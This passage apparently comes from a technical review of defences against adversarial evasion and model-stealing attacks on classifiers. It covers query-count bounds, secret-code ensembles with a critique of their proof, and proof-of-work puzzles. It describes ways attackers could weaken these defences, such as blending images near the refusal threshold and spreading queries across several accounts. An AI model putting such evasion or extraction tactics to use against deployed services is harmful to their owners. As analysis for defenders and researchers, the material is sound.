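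They also study a network with squared activations that has to distinguish points on two concentric spheres. In a simplified model of its errors, the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to d, the number of features. Extending this result to the actual network relies on a conjecture, and they expect about d² queries to be enough to attack it. Both tasks are artificial, and neither bound carries over to deployed image classifiers.

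A more general theorem links the minimum number of queries to accuracy. Let δ be the classifier's error on ordinary inputs and η the error that a fully informed attacker could cause. Suppose also that no input on or near the data is misclassified by more than a share Cδ of the classifiers that training might produce. The attacker then needs at least

log₂(η/(3Cδ))

queries. Accuracy helps the defender here, whereas it lowers the error floor under random switching. But the effect is small. With η = 50% and C = 1, an error of 1% guarantees about four queries, and an error of one in a million guarantees about 17. The condition may also fail for real networks, because different training runs can share the same weak spots.

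Głuch and Urbanke also describe a universal defence, which adds randomness to any two-class classifier and at most doubles its error. A filter that misjudges 3% of mail would misjudge at most 6%. If opposite classes are at least a distance r apart and the attacker can move an input by a distance a, the minimum number of queries grows like

r/(a√d).

This covers deployed networks if their classes are separated in this way, but only against tiny changes. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 features, ignoring constants, a guarantee that an attacker needs at least 1,000 queries would cover only changes smaller than about 1/55,000 of the distance between the classes. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that much more work is needed, and that a similar defence whose minimum number of queries is exponential in d would arguably solve the problem.

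### Ensembles with a secret code

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, try to create uncertainty deliberately. Their ensemble has M members, each trained to separate two random groups of classes. One member might separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else, and another might do the same for cats and trucks. Each class therefore has its own pattern of M answers, which the defender keeps secret. The ensemble returns the class whose pattern best matches its members' answers, but declines to answer if a share r or more of those answers differ from that pattern.

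The patterns of any two classes differ in about half of their positions. To turn a cat into a ship, an attacker has to change close to half of the members' answers, and has to change the right ones. Let δ be the probability that an altered image fails to fool a newly trained random member that puts the two classes in different groups. If δ/2 is greater than r, the attacker's chance of success is supposedly less than

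exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

With δ = 0.3 and r = 0.05, the bound is about 13.5% for 100 members and 0.005% for 500.

The published proof omits a factor of N − 1 from its final bound, though earlier steps include it. The factor is needed because the attacker can succeed by reaching any of the other N − 1 classes. With ten classes, the bound should be nine times as high. It is then about 0.04% for 500 members, and it gives no guarantee for 100.

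There is a more serious problem in the step meant to show that the answers to the attacker's queries almost never depend on any single member. This step treats the members' combined answers as a uniformly random pattern, but the combined answers to a clear image of a cat should be close to the pattern for cats. An attacker could blend images until the ensemble is about to decline to answer, and one member's answer could then determine the result. For 500 members and r = 0.05, this could happen for roughly 8% of secret codes, whereas the proof gives a negligible probability. The proof therefore needs repair before it can support the bound against attackers who make queries, although this flaw doesn't show that the ensemble is easy to attack.

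Even a repaired proof would depend on an unproved assumption about δ. Shi and colleagues assume that δ does not fall too quickly as the number of classes grows, but this does not constrain δ for a task with exactly ten classes. They therefore estimated success rates on CIFAR-10 using 40 random members and two standard attacks. For most pairs of classes, the attacks failed often enough to support the assumption. Frogs were the exception, as many images were easy to get misclassified as frogs, perhaps because every member learned to detect frogs whatever group they were in.

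The proof also requires the attacker to choose all queries before seeing any answers. Real attackers usually adapt their queries to earlier answers. The ensemble did well in an experiment with ten rounds of adaptation, but that experiment tested only one attack and counted every refusal to answer as a success for the defender.

The bound applies to evasion rather than imitation. Because the ensemble is a fixed rule, the floor on imitation error is zero. For ten classes and 500 members, the secret code has 5,000 bits. If the attacker knows the training procedure, the earlier finite-class bound implies that about 347,000 answers to random inputs are enough to identify a code that reproduces at least 99% of the ensemble's answers. Finding that code might still take too much computation.

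### Attack or defence

More recent theory asks when one attack can fool every defender. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, let the attacker send any inputs and let the defender flag suspicious ones. They measure resources by the size of the circuit each side can run. For every classification task that is learnable with modest resources, they prove that at least one of two things exists:

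- an attack of size about S that fools every defender much smaller than √S, without looking noticeably different from ordinary inputs;
- a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S.

A party that can run 10^12 operations would therefore face opponents that can run fewer than about a million, ignoring constants. In the second case, the defence works even though the defender publishes the model, so it doesn't rely on making the model hard to copy.

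The theorem covers real classification tasks in principle, but its guarantees are weak. In one version, the attack makes every small defender wrong on at least 21% of the attack's inputs. The corresponding defence guarantees only that the model is wrong on at most 54% of an attacker's inputs, or that the rates at which it flags those inputs and ordinary ones differ by at least 0.1 percentage points. The owner of a particular classifier also can't determine from the theorem which of the two exists. The tasks for which Gluch and colleagues construct a transferable attack contain encrypted data designed for the purpose.

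### Charging for answers

A defender can also leave the answers unchanged but make users do more computation to get them. Dziedzic and colleagues require each user to solve a puzzle before reading a prediction. The user must find a string that, when combined with a challenge from the server and hashed, produces an output beginning with k zero bits. This takes 2^k attempts on average, while the server can check the solution with a single hash.

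The server makes the puzzles harder for users whose queries seem to reveal more. To estimate how much a query reveals, it trains 50 or 250 models on the defender's data and compares their answers to the query. The answers mostly match on ordinary inputs and differ more on strange ones, so strange queries lead to harder puzzles. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, with the MixMatch attack described earlier in the first row.

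| Source of queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, plus unlabelled ones | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 92.2% |
| Ordinary images only | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 66.0% |
| Images from another collection | 30,000 | 494 s | 86,185 s | 88.7% |
| Synthetic images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 88.0% |

The puzzles made the attack with images from another collection about 174 times slower, but the attack that produced the best copy took only 24% longer. Its queries looked like those of an honest customer, so the server gave it puzzles of similar difficulty. Even the 174-fold increase meant only about a day of computing, and an attacker could shorten that by using more machines.

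This defence works with deployed networks and doesn't reduce their accuracy. But it doesn't guarantee a minimum number of queries or a minimum imitation error, because an attacker who accepts the extra burden receives exactly the same information as before. That burden has also been measured only for particular attacks, and no minimum has been proved.

Attackers may be able to avoid much of the computational work by opening several accounts. The required work grows exponentially with how far an account's estimated leakage exceeds an honest user's. Splitting the excess evenly between two accounts therefore reduces the work for each to its square root. If one account faced 10,000 units of work, two would face about 100 each. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that attackers would still have to solve puzzles on every account. They also suggest setting the work for each query separately, which would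 remove the advantage of splitting, but they did not test this.
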